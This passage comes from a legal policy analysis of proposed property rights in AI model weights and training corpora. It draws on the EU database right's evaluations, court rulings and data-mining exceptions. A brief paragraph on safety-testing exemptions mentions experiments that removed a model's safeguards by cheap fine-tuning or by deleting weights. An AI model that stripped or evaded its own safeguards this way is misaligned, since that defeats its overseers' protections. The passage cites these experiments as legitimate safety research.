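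Kop (2020), in *AI & Intellectual Property*, reaches a similar conclusion. Kop divides an AI system into seven components, including the code, the training corpus, the hardware and the "inference model" that applies what the system has learned, and matches each to existing rights. Kop finds that patents, copyright, trade secrets and database rights together seem sufficient and even overlap, so further layers "do not seem advisable". Existing rights fit the inference model least well. Kop concedes that trade secrecy doesn't prevent reverse engineering and proposes to fill the gap with contracts, which wouldn't bind Ben. Kop also suggests the EU database right, which probably doesn't cover weights. Kop's broader concern, which applies even if present law has gaps, is that expanding exclusive rights in new technical fields slows the spread of technology and makes it harder to build on earlier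 work.

The Zurich project objects to new rights in what AI systems produce, though people sometimes cite it as opposing rights in models. Picht and Thouvenin find no evidence of a market failure in AI outputs, and argue that none of the intellectual property rights created in the previous 50 years has been a real success. They also warn that new rights add transaction costs and can lead to an "anti-commons", in which so many people hold rights over something that nobody can easily use it. Both concerns would apply to a right in models too, but Picht and Thouvenin accept that some protection for AI systems themselves may be important. They recommend research into a single right for all software, including AI systems, which could eventually replace the present mix of copyright and patents, though they compare a change on that scale to open-heart surgery.

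Henderson and Lemley have written about the contracts that set AI companies' terms of use. They think legislatures should decide which uses of AI are harmful and prohibit those, instead of having the law enforce whatever restrictions a company writes. Their argument applies more strongly to property rights. An owner could use the same right to stop someone from selling a version of its model built for fraud and to stop a small competitor from offering a better version.

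### The fairness objection

Developers trained their models on other people's writing, pictures and code, often without permission. Critics ask why a company that took so much freely should be able to stop others taking from it.

In its letter, the Intellectual Property Owners Association argued that training on copyrighted works would probably be fair use in the United States, partly because any single work contributes so little to the result, but also suggested that the resulting weights might need a right of their own. Many authors dispute the fair use claim. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) counts more than a hundred pending copyright suits over generative AI, most of them about training. The *AI Governance Guide* (2026) from IFRRO, an international federation of copyright licensing bodies, devotes a chapter to the importance of licensing works for training.

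The fairness objection is much stronger against an output-reaching right than against a copy-only right. People often own things they made after learning from others. A historian who reads hundreds of library books and then writes one owns the copyright in it, but that copyright doesn't stop anyone learning from the book. A copy-only right is similar, since it leaves rivals free to study a model's answers. An output-reaching right would forbid rivals to learn from those answers, even though the developer was free to learn from everyone else.

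It still has some force against a copy-only right, because the historian paid for the books or borrowed them lawfully, and some developers may have done neither. Legislators could limit the right to developers that obtained their training data lawfully, or to those that paid into a fund for authors. Franceschelli and colleagues suggest that if the law treated weights as a copy or derivative of the training works, running the model would need the authors' permission, and authors could ask for compensation even if the developer owned a sui generis right in the file. Courts disagree about whether models contain copies of the works they were trained on. The Munich court found copies of song lyrics in OpenAI's models, but an English court held in *Getty Images v Stability AI* that an image model was not itself an infringing copy of Getty's pictures.

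### Choices in drafting the right

Engineers use "model" broadly. *IP Protection in the Era of Visual Generative AI* (2026), a technical survey, counts architectures, training recipes and patterns of behaviour, as well as weights, among the assets to protect. A right in behaviour would come close to owning an ability, such as translating Korean well, however a rival achieved it. A right in the weight file is far easier to define, but it would also have to cover altered versions. Compressing each weight from 16 bits to 4 changes almost every number but leaves the model behaving much as before, so comparing files number by number would miss an obvious copy. A better test would be whether somebody made the disputed file from the owner's, although the owner would have to prove it.

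**Investment threshold.** A statute for weights would have to count money spent on creating them, which the Court of Justice refused to do for databases. It would also have to define which spending counts. Final training runs took about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute spending in 2024. If a developer spent $500 million in the same proportions, it could claim only about $50 million under a statute that counted final runs and excluded failed experiments.

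A low threshold creates a different problem, because several companies could hold rights in the same model. Franceschelli and colleagues think the weights of a fine-tuned model would qualify separately for the database right. If a second company fine-tuned the first company's model and a third fine-tuned the result, a customer might need permission from all three. A threshold of, say, $10 million would exclude most fine-tuners and prevent much of this overlap, but it would also deny the right to small developers.

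**Forbidden acts.** Computers copy weights into memory to run them, so even a ban on copying could amount to a ban on use. If the drafters exempted these temporary copies, Ben would infringe by downloading the file but not by running it. They would also have to decide whether to excuse people who had no reason to know that a copy was unauthorised.

**Term.** The database right lasts 15 years, so it would protect GPT-3, a 2020 model, until the start of 2036, long after anyone would pay much for it. Kop mentions terms of 3 to 10 years for inventions made by AI, and compulsory licences, which let others use an invention for a set fee. The lower end of that range seems closer to the commercial life of a frontier model.

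**Research and safety testing.** Outside researchers often need to alter a model to learn how safe it is. Henderson and Lemley cite one experiment in which researchers removed ChatGPT's safeguards with less than a dollar's worth of fine-tuning through OpenAI's service. In another, deleting 3% of a model's weights removed its guardrails. If the right covered altered versions, an owner could forbid experiments like the second on published weights unless the statute made an exception.

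The database right is a poor template here. Article 9 of the Directive lets member states permit extraction for scientific research, but only for non-commercial purposes, so Picht and Thouvenin overstate the problem when they say the Directive has no research exemption. A safety-testing company that charges for its work would need a broader exemption. Picht and Thouvenin also point out that an exemption doesn't give anyone access. It would protect a researcher who already had the weights, but wouldn't oblige the developer of a closed model to hand them over.

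**Registration or deposit.** For software, Picht and Thouvenin suggest a weak, short right that arises automatically and a stronger one for owners who register and perhaps disclose their source code. Registration would tell the public what is protected and when the protection ends. But a public office holding copies of frontier weights would attract thieves. The owner could instead register a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code computed from the file. Kop describes a comparable service in the Benelux countries, the i-Depot, which time-stamps ideas. A registered fingerprint can prove that a developer had a particular file on a given date, but altering a single weight changes the fingerprint completely, so it can't show that a fine-tuned model came from the original.

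**Foreign owners.** The database right's nationality rules would exclude most frontier developers. A new right could protect everyone, or only developers from countries that offer the same protection in return. Reciprocity pressures other governments to pass a similar law. Until the United States did, anyone in the EU could copy an American model without infringing the new right, though other laws might still apply.

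### One model and four events

Suppose a developer spends $500 million on a model. Consider four possible events separately:

- While the model is closed, a thief copies the weight file from the developer's servers and posts it online.
- The developer publishes the weights under a licence that forbids resale. A company spends $2 million on fine-tuning them and sells the result.
- A firm opens an account, collects millions of the model's answers and trains its own model on them.
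- A rival trains a similar model from scratch, using none of the developer's files or outputs.

The table assumes that the developer qualifies for the right and that no exception applies.

| Event | Liable under present law | Liable under a copy-only right | Liable under an output-reaching right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of the file | The thief, but usually not people who download the file once it has spread | The thief and everyone who copies or distributes the file | The same people, and anyone who trains on a stolen copy's outputs |
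| Fine-tuning and resale | The reseller, if it accepted the licence and a court enforces it; in China, perhaps a competitor that did not accept it | The reseller, and customers who copy the fine-tuned model | The same people, and anyone who trains on the fine-tuned model's outputs, if the right covers them |
| Distillation | The account holder, for breach of contract, if a court enforces the terms | Nobody beyond those liable now | The firm that trained its model on the outputs |
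| Independent training | Nobody, unless the rival uses a patented method | Nobody beyond those liable now | Nobody beyond those liable now |

A copy-only right would matter most for the later recipients in the first two events, because the thief is already liable and, in many cases, so is the reseller. The reseller's $2 million of work complicates the remedy, though. A court could stop all sales, or let them continue and order the reseller to pay the original developer a share. The statute would need to specify which, because the fine-tuned version might be useful to people whom the original doesn't serve.

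The output-reaching right would make the largest change in the third event. In the terms that Henderson and Lemley collected in 2024, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all restrict the use of their services to build competing AI. Meta had a similar ban for Llama 2 but dropped it for Llama 3.1. Henderson and Lemley regard bans on competition as "noxious" public policy, and argue that antitrust law or the doctrine of copyright misuse could invalidate some of them. An output-reaching right would give these bans a statutory basis and extend them to people who never agreed to them.

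A special right that covered outputs would also conflict with OpenAI's and Anthropic's consumer terms, which assign to the user whatever rights the companies have in outputs. A customer could own an essay that the model wrote and still need the developer's permission to train another model on it.

The two rights would have applied differently to Alpaca, a small model that Stanford researchers made in 2023 by fine-tuning Meta's Llama weights on answers from an OpenAI model. The researchers would have needed permission only from Meta under a copy-only right, but from OpenAI as well under an output-reaching right.

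Even independent training, which looks like the easiest of the four events, would make a rival liable under a strict output-reaching right if its corpus contained the developer's outputs. Trade-secret law permits independent training, as *Trade Secrets in the Artificial Intelligence Era* notes, and neither version of the new right is meant to change that. But the web now contains a great deal of text written by AI models, so a rival that collects web pages will probably pick up some of the developer's outputs without knowing it. The drafters could avoid this liability by requiring knowledge, as Japan does for people who receive limited provision data from a wrongdoer. The developer would then have to prove what the rival knew about the origin of particular pages among billions.

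## Did the EU database right lead to more databases?

The EU database right is the closest precedent for judging how much a special right in model weights would increase their production. The European Commission evaluated the database right's effects in 2005 and 2018, and both times found no proven impact on the production of databases. But the evidence was so limited that both evaluations could have missed a modest effect.

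### Why Europe created the right

Before 1996, EU countries treated databases in very different ways. British and Irish courts gave copyright to a compilation simply because somebody had worked hard on it, an approach lawyers call "sweat of the brow" (Bitton, 2008, *Exploring European Union Copyright Policy Through the Lens of the Database Directive*). Most continental countries required some creativity in selecting or arranging the material, though many also let compilers sue for wholesale copying under unfair competition law. The Nordic countries had a "catalogue rule" that protected long lists and tables whether or not they were creative.

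Two court decisions in 1991 made the gaps more visible. A Dutch man had copied the 230,000 keywords of a leading dictionary into a database for crossword enthusiasts. The Dutch Supreme Court held that a collection of facts has no copyright unless the selection expresses its maker's personal views. A lower court later decided that the dictionary's selection met this test. Soon after the Dutch Supreme Court's ruling, the US Supreme Court decided *Feist*, the telephone directory case. When the Commission proposed a directive in 1992, it cited *Feist* as a sign that electronic databases might lose copyright protection however much their makers had spent on them.

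The Directive set a single test of creativity for copyright and added a new right for databases that fail it. It was meant to harmonise national laws, balance the interests of makers and users, and raise investment in databases. According to the European Commission's *Evaluation of Directive 96/9/EC on the legal protection of databases* (2018), lawmakers particularly wanted to close the gap in database production between the EU and the United States. They had some reason to think legal protection would help, because the United Kingdom protected uncreative databases strongly and clearly led the rest of the EU in making them. But the UK also had a mature industry and the advantage of publishing in English, so its lead may have had little to do with copyright.

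The United States never adopted a similar right, although several members of Congress tried. *History of Database Protection* (Linn, 2000), a guide for scientists, lists failed bills and others then under discussion. The most recent bill the European Commission mentions, the Database and Collections of Information Misappropriation Act, failed in the 2003–2004 Congress. American lawmakers worried about creating an indirect property right over data, and considered existing protection sufficient. Bitton notes that the American database industry was also split on the question. The EU, by contrast, has had the right since the late 1990s. Most attempts to measure the right's effect therefore compare the two, which are the world's largest producers of databases.

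### What the counts show

Makers don't have to register a database to get the right, so there is no official count of protected databases. Researchers have relied instead on the Gale Directory of Databases, a commercial catalogue of databases and their producers around the world.

Industry Canada, a Canadian government department, commissioned an early study from Stephen Maurer, an American lawyer. *Database Protection and Academic Research* (Onsrud, 2001) summarises his method and results. Maurer tracked 1,164 database providers in Canada, the United States, Britain, Germany and France from 1993 to 2001, and interviewed officials, lawyers, academics and business executives. The new European laws seemed to bring a one-time jump in database production and in the number of firms entering the industry, but growth returned to its earlier rate from 1999. Maurer advised Canada to wait for clearer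 results before copying Europe.

The jump is the best evidence that the right had an effect, especially since the United States had no similar jump in new firms. Bitton points out that the jump could have had a more lasting effect than Maurer's result suggests. The data show how many firms entered each year, not how many stayed in business, and if a large group of newcomers survived, the industry would have grown permanently. But the jump occurred in Britain as well as in France and Germany, and the new right should have made less difference in Britain, where makers already had copyright in many uncreative databases.

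The Commission published its first evaluation of the right in December 2005. According to Copyright Evidence's summary, *Commission of the European Communities (2005a)*, Gale listed 3,092 EU databases in 1998, 4,085 in 2001 and 3,095 in 2004. Production thus grew by almost a third and then fell back to about its 1998 level. The Commission called the right's economic impact "unproven".

For its second evaluation, the Commission hired a team of consultants and legal scholars to extend the figures to 2013. By then Gale listed 4,684 European databases, about 50% more than in 2004, and 14,604 American ones. The table below gives each region's share of the world's databases and the counts for 2013. The figures for 1996 and 2001 compare Western Europe with all of North America.

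| Year | Europe | United States | American databases for each European one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 22% | 69% | 3.1 |
| 2001 | 34% | 60% | 1.8 |
| 2002 | 33% | 62% | 1.9 |
| 2004 | 24% | 72% | 3.0 |
| 2013 | 4,684 | 14,604 | 3.1 |

The Commission's shares suggest that Europe gained a lot of ground in the five years after the Directive, lost most of it in the next three, and finished roughly where it began. People often describe these years as a European decline. EDRi's *Evaluation of EU rules on databases* (2006), from a European digital rights group, quotes the Commission's statement that the ratio of European to American databases went from nearly 1:2 in 1996 to 1:3 in 2004. But the Commission's shares already give a ratio of about 1:3 for 1996, and Canada would have had to produce around a quarter of the world's databases to reconcile the two figures. In either case, the gap with the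 United States did not close.

### Would the counts reveal an effect?

Gale entries are a poor measure of a database's size or value. A small trade directory and a legal database that costs a hundred times as much can each be one entry. While the Commission was counting databases, publishers also moved from selling them as separate products, such as CD-ROMs, to offering many through a single online portal. If a publisher merged ten CD-ROMs into one portal, its entries could fall from ten to one while its customers got the same data or more. Britain's Newspaper Society, a trade body for publishers, told the Commission that the Gale figures had little value as evidence.

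The move to portals might explain why the number of European entries fell after 2001. It is a weaker explanation for the fall in Europe's share, because American publishers were moving online as well. It would explain that fall only if European publishers merged their products sooner or more thoroughly than the Americans did, and the Gale figures don't show whether they did.

Gale's methods are another source of error. Fisher, Chicot and colleagues (2018), who extended the figures in *Study in support of the evaluation of Directive 96/9/EC*, found that entries fell in Europe, the United States and the world as a whole shortly before 2013. They suspected that this partly reflected how much effort Gale put into collecting data. Gale gave the year of first publication for only 4.3% of databases, which makes it hard to tell when production rose or fell. The team also couldn't rule out that Gale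 gathered records proportionally by region, in which case a stable ratio between Europe and America might reflect Gale's methods more than the industry itself. The transatlantic comparison has no figures for 2005 to 2007.

Even with perfect counts, it would be hard to isolate the effect of the database right, because the United States differs from Europe in many ways besides its database law. American publishers had a large domestic market with one main language, and American companies and consumers went online early. According to a lawyer cited by Bitton, European publishers in the 1990s also had to contend with expensive telecommunications and customers who owned few CD-ROM drives. Most databases also serve a local market. Fisher and colleagues found that 68% of databases made in the EU concentrated on EU data, compared with 5% of those made in the United States. The number of databases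 made in each place therefore depends heavily on domestic demand, which a right for makers does little to change.

Comparing European countries with each other could avoid some of these problems, because they adopted the right at different times. Britain, Germany and Sweden met the deadline of 1 January 1998. Italy and the Netherlands followed in 1999, Greece and Portugal in 2000, and Ireland and Luxembourg in 2001. If the right increased database production, that growth should have started earlier in Germany than in Italy. This would be a cleaner test than a comparison with the United States, although several of the late adopters are small markets with few databases to count.

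The right also became narrower in November 2004, when the Court of Justice ruled that spending on creating data does not count towards qualifying for it. The number of European entries then rose sharply until 2008. The European Commission links the rise to the digitisation of older databases, and most of the publishers in Gale's directory kept the right because they collect their information from outside sources. The rise therefore does not show that weaker protection increased production.

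The ruling provided a small natural experiment on businesses that create their own data. Pinsent Masons' *Should Europe repeal its database law* reports that the ruling ruined the British Horseracing Board's plans to license its database, which the Board valued at £100 million a year in income. The European Commission points out that the Board and the football leagues kept producing their lists anyway. They had little choice, since nobody can run a race or a football season without a list of who is taking part. The example shows that an owner can value a right very highly without needing it as an incentive, but it doesn't show what a publisher would do if selling the database were its whole business.

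### No proven effect, or proof of no effect?

Supporters and critics of the right both sometimes blur these two claims, as do Fisher and colleagues. They write at one point that the "inevitable inference" from the Gale data is that no positive effect on the number of databases can be attributed to the right, but they conclude that its effect "remains unproven" because the evidence is scarce and inconclusive. The second statement is better. The Commission took the same view in 2018, when it added "a note of caution" to its finding of no proven impact.

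If the right had raised European production by 5%, the effect would be too small to detect in Gale's counts, even if they were accurate. On the 1998 total, 5% is about 155 databases. The count rose by 993 over the next three years and fell by 990 over the three after that.

A very large effect would have been easier to detect. Europe would have needed nearly 10,000 more databases to match the United States in 2013. Something else could have reduced European production while the right increased it, but nobody has identified a cause big enough to hide an increase that large. The data are therefore strong evidence against the hope that the right would close the transatlantic gap, but very little evidence on whether it raised production by a few percent.

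How much this matters depends on who bears the burden of proof. Onsrud later added to the slides legal scholar Mark Davison's view that the Directive was a mistake, because Europe had accepted the costs of a new right and the evidence suggested no benefit. His view overstates what the data show, but it is reasonable if those who propose an exclusive right have to show that it works. The European Commission accepts much the same standard, writing that the extra protection is "economically justified only if it creates additional incentives" to produce databases. Under that standard, uncertainty about the benefit counts against the right.

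Advocates of a right in model weights also can't cite the database right as a policy that worked, though their opponents can't fairly claim it proves that such rights never work.

### What database owners said

Since the counts were inconclusive, the Commission also sent an online survey to 500 European companies and organisations in 2005, and 101 replied. Pinsent Masons reports that 75% of them knew about the right, and that 80% of those felt "protected" or "well protected" by it. That is about 60 of the 500 contacted. Those that cared about the right were probably more likely to reply, and feeling protected does not mean that they invested more in databases.

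Database owners answered direct questions about investment in two parts of the 2018 evaluation, and their answers differed. In a public consultation with 113 responses, 50.8% of owners agreed that the right encouraged investment in information processing systems or stimulated the production of databases. Among all respondents, including users, 41.3% agreed and 45.2% disagreed. In a separate online survey, most owners said that the Directive had not influenced their own decisions to invest in collecting or generating data, setting up a database or checking its contents.

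Both answers could be sincere, since an owner might believe that the right encourages investment in general while knowing that it made no difference to their own plans. The answer about their own plans is probably more informative, because owners know more about their own decisions than about the industry's and have little reason to understate the benefits of a right they want to keep. But it comes from a small group. Fisher and colleagues report 145 replies from makers and users of databases and 92 from experts, while the Commission gives 105 and 66 for what appears to be the same survey. Fisher and colleagues also warn that the sample doesn't represent the industry as a whole.

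One reason the right had so little influence may be that many users had never heard of it or barely understood it. People who don't know about a right may infringe it by accident, so makers couldn't count on it to prevent copying. That gave them less reason to spend money on databases that would qualify. The law's vagueness probably made this worse. In the public consultation, 62.4% of respondents found the requirement of a "substantial investment" unclear and difficult to apply.

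### Protection against third parties

Commercial publishers, by contrast, said at a workshop the consultants held in Brussels in November 2017 that they would not invest in creating or maintaining databases without adequate legal protection. Many of the owners who took part in the evaluation said they use contracts with their customers and the database right against everyone else, such as a company that scrapes a database from a website without agreeing to any terms. In the online survey, 32% of makers reported high or moderate benefits from this protection.

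This is the strongest point in the right's favour. It also applies to model weights, because publishers worry about third parties like Ben, who reposted a model.

But the publishers' argument shows only that the right is useful to owners, not that it leads them to produce more databases. A publisher that would have built its database anyway would also want to be able to sue anyone who copied it. Publishers could also need "adequate legal protection" without needing this particular right. In the public consultation, 72.1% of respondents said they relied on contracts always or in most cases, compared with 57.6% for the database right, and many also used technical barriers.

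American publishers face the same kind of copying without a database right. According to Fisher and colleagues, they can use contracts, trade secrets, unfair competition law, computer-crime law and, for creative databases, copyright. Switzerland has no such right either, and nobody asked for one when its government consulted on copyright reform in 2015 and 2016. The Gale figures neither refute nor support the possibility that these countries would have even more databases if they had the right.

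The right can also be hard to enforce. Participants in the Brussels workshop complained that it was expensive to prove that somebody had copied their data once the copier had reformatted it or merged it with other data.

### Why the right survived

In 2005 the Commission listed four options: repealing the Directive, withdrawing only the database right, amending the Directive, or leaving it unchanged. It expected "considerable resistance" from the industry to the first two. It then received 55 submissions, 31 of them from database producers, and most contributors did not want to abolish the right.

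By 2018 abolition looked even harder. Fisher and colleagues thought the Commission should consider it, but warned that taking the right away from existing owners might breach the protection of intellectual property in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The EU could avoid this by letting existing rights expire and granting no new ones. Abolition would also make owners rely again on national unfair competition laws, which vary from country to country, and so undo some of the harmonisation the Directive had achieved.

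As an alternative, they suggested granting the right only to makers who register. Registration would limit the right to makers who want it and would produce the records that both evaluations lacked. A legislature that wanted to try a right in model weights could require registration from the start and give the statute an expiry date. Owners would then have to make the case for renewing the right, rather than critics having to win a repeal.

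## Did the EU database right make data harder to use?

The database right could also have done harm by letting owners lock up information that other people needed. In its 2018 evaluation, the European Commission found no significant lock-up caused by the right. But it found that the right sometimes complicated licensing, because a buyer might have to clear the right as well as agree on a contract.

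Users were still unhappy. In the public consultation, 54.4% of respondents thought the Directive had failed to balance the interests of makers and users. Three quarters of respondents from academia and research had a negative opinion of the balance, but only nine people said they worked in that sector. Of the users who gave an opinion on costs and benefits, 63.5% thought the costs were greater and 19.2% thought the benefits were.

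Users gave milder answers when the consultants' online survey asked about their own costs. Of these users, 48% reported no additional costs from the right, 13% reported moderate costs and none reported high ones. Prices and contract terms worried them considerably more than the Directive's restrictions. The Commission gives the example of a climate institute that wants to use a commercial database compiled from several hydroelectric companies' data. The institute would have to pay the price and accept the contract even without the database right.

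Public bodies were the main exception. EU law encourages the re-use of government data, but public bodies can own database rights too, and some used them to withhold census data, official maps and traffic data. A French court let local authorities refuse to give a website genealogical data on this ground, but France's highest administrative court overturned the decision in 2017. The EU's 2019 Open Data Directive then barred public bodies from using their database rights to prevent re-use.

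### Why the harm stayed small

In 2004 the Court of Justice had already ruled that spending on creating data does not count towards the investment needed to qualify for the right. This removed the most dangerous cases, because a company that creates data is often its only source, as a football league is for its fixture list. A publisher that collects data from elsewhere can still get the right, but a competitor can usually go to the same sources. The right therefore mostly covers databases that somebody else could rebuild.

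Owners also relied on contracts and technical measures such as passwords, and abolishing the right would not have changed either one. Most users in the online survey called contracts an important or very important barrier to access.

This mild record gives little reassurance about a broader right. A statute for model weights would have to count spending on creating them, which would remove the limit that kept single-source data out. Weights are single-source data, because only the developer can supply a particular model's weights. A rival can train a similar model at great expense, but can't collect the same weights elsewhere.

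### Did the right scare users away?

COMMUNIA, an association that campaigns for the public domain, argues in its *Policy paper on the EU Database Directive* (2017) that the right did make data harder to use, because people avoid databases when they are confused about the right or afraid of infringing it. They have some reason to be confused, since the Directive forbids taking a "substantial part" of a database but gives no figure, and national courts have drawn the line anywhere from 20% to 50%. A section of a database can also count as a database of its own. Someone who copies all the French texts in a multilingual corpus might therefore infringe the right even if those texts are only 5% of the corpus.

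The Commission's surveys could easily miss this kind of harm, since someone who gives up on a project at the start has no licensing dispute to report. But COMMUNIA doesn't measure it either. The closest figure is from the online survey, where 19% of users reported moderate costs from finding and using alternative data that the right doesn't cover. That suggests some people avoided protected databases at a bearable cost. In the public consultation, 63% of users who gave an opinion had used their freedom to take insubstantial parts of a database without permission, so the right did not deter everyone from using protected databases.

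COMMUNIA also points to Wikidata, a free database of facts, and Europeana, an online collection of European cultural heritage. Both released their data under CC0, a standard notice that waives copyright and database rights. These examples are better evidence that the database right is a nuisance than that it locks up data, because the projects could waive a right they didn't want with a free legal tool.

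*The Database Directive*, a critique from the copyright campaign CopyBuzz, quotes the European Parliament's harsher view that the Directive is "an impediment to the development of a European data-driven economy". The Commission's evidence doesn't support a claim that strong, but it is consistent with a moderate chilling effect that nobody has measured.

### Contracts without a right

A database owner can sometimes restrict users more tightly if it has no database right. This follows from a judgment of the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) about flight prices. PR Aviation ran a website where travellers could compare and book low-cost flights, and it collected Ryanair's flight data automatically. To use Ryanair's site, visitors had to tick a box accepting terms that banned such collection for commercial purposes.

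A Dutch appeal court decided that Ryanair had not shown a substantial investment in its data, so Ryanair had no database right and relied on its contract instead. PR Aviation replied that the Directive gives lawful users some freedoms that no contract can remove, such as taking insubstantial parts of a published database. In *Ryanair Ltd v PR Aviation BV* (2015), the CJEU held that these freedoms apply only to databases protected by copyright or the database right. The owner of any other database can impose any contractual restrictions that national law allows.

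The judges rejected the argument that this made protection pointless, because the owner of a protected database gets its right automatically, without having to arrange a contract. National courts can also refuse to enforce unreasonable terms. An Amsterdam appeal court did so in 2016, in a case about restrictions printed in the manual of an unprotected database.

A right in model weights could produce the same anomaly. Suppose a statute protects only models that cost at least $10 million, and lets safety researchers test protected models regardless of the licence terms. The developer of a $5 million model could then forbid testing by anyone who accepted its licence, while the developer of a $500 million model could not. To avoid this, the drafters would have to extend the researchers' freedom to unprotected models too.

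### Copying that does no harm

The Court later narrowed the right in a case involving CV-Online, a Latvian company that ran a website of job advertisements. Another company, Melons, owned a search engine that copied several such sites onto its own server and let people search them all at once. Its results showed each job's title, employer, location and date, with a link to the original advertisement.

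In *CV-Online Latvia v Melons* (2021), the CJEU held that a search engine like the one Melons runs extracts and re-uses the databases it copies, but that a database's maker can forbid this only if it threatens the maker's chance of recovering its investment. Courts have to weigh the maker's interest against the interest of users and competitors in getting information and building new products from it. The CJEU noted that services like Melons make information easier to search and help competition. It left the Latvian court to decide whether CV-Online's investment was at risk.

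Before the *CV-Online* judgment, the Court tended to interpret the database maker's powers broadly, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Access to information and competition concerns*. In 2013, for example, it ruled for a used-car advertising website against a service that searched several such sites at once. Derclaye and Husovec, in *Sui Generis Database Protection 2.0*, describe the database right as a policy experiment with discouraging results and think *CV-Online* changed its course.

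Under the same test, a right in weights would work more like a rule against unfair competition than like ordinary property. A company that resold a developer's model at a lower price would probably infringe. Ben, running a reposted copy at home, probably would not, unless the developer could show that thousands of people like him were costing it sales. The test is poorly suited to security concerns, because a criminal group that used stolen weights for fraud could do great damage without taking any customers from the developer.

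If the legislature left out the *CV-Online* test, the developer could stop even harmless uses, because it would not have to prove commercial harm. Database owners had a similar rule until 2021, so the Commission's finding that the right locked up little data does not depend on *CV-Online*. It depends much more on the rule about created data.

### Mining text and data for training

The question of access arises more directly for corpora than for weights, because developers build corpora largely from material that other people wrote or collected. The EU's 2019 copyright directive contains two exceptions for text and data mining, the automated analysis of digital text and data to generate information. Both exceptions apply to the database right as well as to copyright, and both require lawful access to the material.

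Article 3 lets research organisations and cultural heritage institutions mine material for scientific research, and contracts cannot override this. Article 4 lets anyone mine for any purpose unless the owner has expressly reserved its rights. For material on the public web, the owner must do this in a suitable form, such as a machine-readable notice. A university can therefore copy a published corpus for research despite such a notice, while a start-up would need permission.

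The requirement of lawful access may matter more than the notice. Kretschmer, Margoni and Oruç (2024), in *Copyright Law and the Lifecycle of Machine Learning Models*, warn that it may let owners decide whether machine learning can take place, because owners control access. In one of their case studies, researchers use listings from the rental site Airbnb to study housing markets. Airbnb's terms forbid scraping, and its programming interface is open only to selected developers and partners. Some researchers instead use data from a commercial analytics firm or from Inside Airbnb, a public-interest project that appears to rely on American law to collect listings without permission. Kretschmer and colleagues expect EU policy to make machine learning depend entirely on copyright licences, which they think could harm competition, innovation and research.

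It is also unsettled whether training a generative model counts as mining. A study published by the European Parliament's legal affairs committee in July 2025 concluded that large-scale training goes far beyond the exceptions. The study called for a system that puts more weight on consent and payment, according to Jones Day's *European Parliament's New Study on Generative AI and Copyright*.

A case before the Court of Justice raises the question of whether the text and data mining exception covers AI training. Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, accuses Google of using its news articles to train the Gemini models and to answer users' queries. In November 2026 Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, whose opinions advise the Court but don't bind it, recommended that it decline to answer the questions about training. According to the CJEU's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia*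 (2026), he did so because nothing shows that Google trained on the articles and because training is not an "online use" of a press publication. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, Szpunar (2026) nevertheless gives a provisional analysis, in which he treats training as involving reproduction but finds no conflict with the normal exploitation of the works. This suggests that the exception covers training.

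Legislators may change the exceptions anyway. In March 2026 the European Parliament adopted a resolution calling the present rules insufficient for generative AI. In reply, the Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution* (2026) promised to examine the mining exceptions as part of a review of the 2019 directive. The Commission is also studying a central registry in which owners could reserve their rights, and may propose measures to make licensing easier. It opened a call for evidence in May (CMS 2026). The consumer group Euroconsumers (2026) asked the Commission to keep and strengthen the exceptions, as did the think tank ITIF in its *Comments to European Commission Regarding the Copyright Environment in Europe* (2026).

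### How other countries treat machine learning

The EU's rules look more restrictive than those of Japan and the United States. *The Fourth Industrial Revolution* (White, 2025), a doctoral thesis, compares how copyright law affects machine learning in Japan, the United States, the EU and the United Kingdom, and also covers the database right in the EU and the UK. Japan passed the world's first copyright exception for data mining in 2009. In 2018 it adopted a broader exception for uses whose purpose isn't to enjoy the thoughts or sentiments in a work. American courts apply fair use, a flexible test that considers factors such as the purpose of the copying and the harm to the market for the original. Britain's 2014 mining exception covered only non-commercial research.

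White argues that copyright contributes to economic imbalances in AI markets and that well-designed exceptions could increase competition. White also proposes an exception that would give others access to AI model software, which is nearly the opposite of a new exclusive right. But the thesis compares legal rules, so it can't measure how much they reduce machine learning in Europe. The United States would probably lead in AI under almost any copyright law, given its advantages in capital, computing power and large technology companies.

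### Data from machines

The EU has meanwhile narrowed the database right for machine-recorded data, which is increasingly valuable. Courts had begun to make the distinction between creating data and obtaining it less clear. In 2010, for example, Germany's Federal Court of Justice accepted a database right in machine-recorded motorway toll data, reasoning that the operator was recording facts that already existed. By the same reasoning, a carmaker might have claimed the right in all the data its customers' cars recorded.

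Under Article 43 of the European Union's *Data Act* (2023), the database right does not apply to data generated by or obtained from a connected product, such as a car or an industrial robot. According to the recital in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 43 Data Act*, the legislature wanted to stop companies using the right to obstruct customers from seeing and sharing the data from their own devices. The Act has applied since September 2025. Two months later, the Commission proposed amending the Act as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. Osborne Clarke's *Changes made in the Data Act* (2025) sets out the proposed amendments.

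A company that trains a driving model on recordings from its cars therefore has no database right in the recordings, but it can still keep them private. EU Law Analysis (2024) points out that Article 43 gives researchers no right of access, and that companies can still use contracts and technical barriers to keep them out. *Ryanair* strengthens those contracts, because the freedoms the Directive guarantees to users no longer apply once the right is gone. Removing an exclusive right opens up data only if the law also limits such contracts or requires the holder to share.

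### What a broader right in corpora would do

If the cost of creating data counted as investment under a new right, that right would cover synthetic text, machine-made labels and other material that the present right probably does not cover. Its effects would depend heavily on how much investment it required. A German court accepted €4,000 as a substantial investment in a database, a threshold that almost any carefully prepared dataset would meet.

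Small developers could then need permission from many owners. The developers of Motif 3 used 57 datasets. If a different owner had a right in each, and each permission took €2,000 of legal work, the developer would spend €114,000 before paying any licence fees. A frontier developer could easily afford this, but a start-up might have to spend less on computing power to cover it. The actual cost would be lower, since many datasets come with open licences and a mining exception might cover others. CopyBuzz argues that new rights generally favour large, established firms, and cites a warning from the European consumer organisation BEUC that the database right raised barriers to entry. The freedom to take insubstantial parts of a dataset would not help much, because an incomplete dataset is less useful for training.

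Some small companies would gain from a right in training corpora. A firm that spent two years preparing medical conversations for training could sell the corpus to many customers and sue anyone who reposted it. Without the right, it might sell to one trusted buyer or keep the corpus secret. A right in corpora could also make some data easier to get, since database users in the Commission's survey said one benefit of the EU database right was access to databases that would not otherwise exist.

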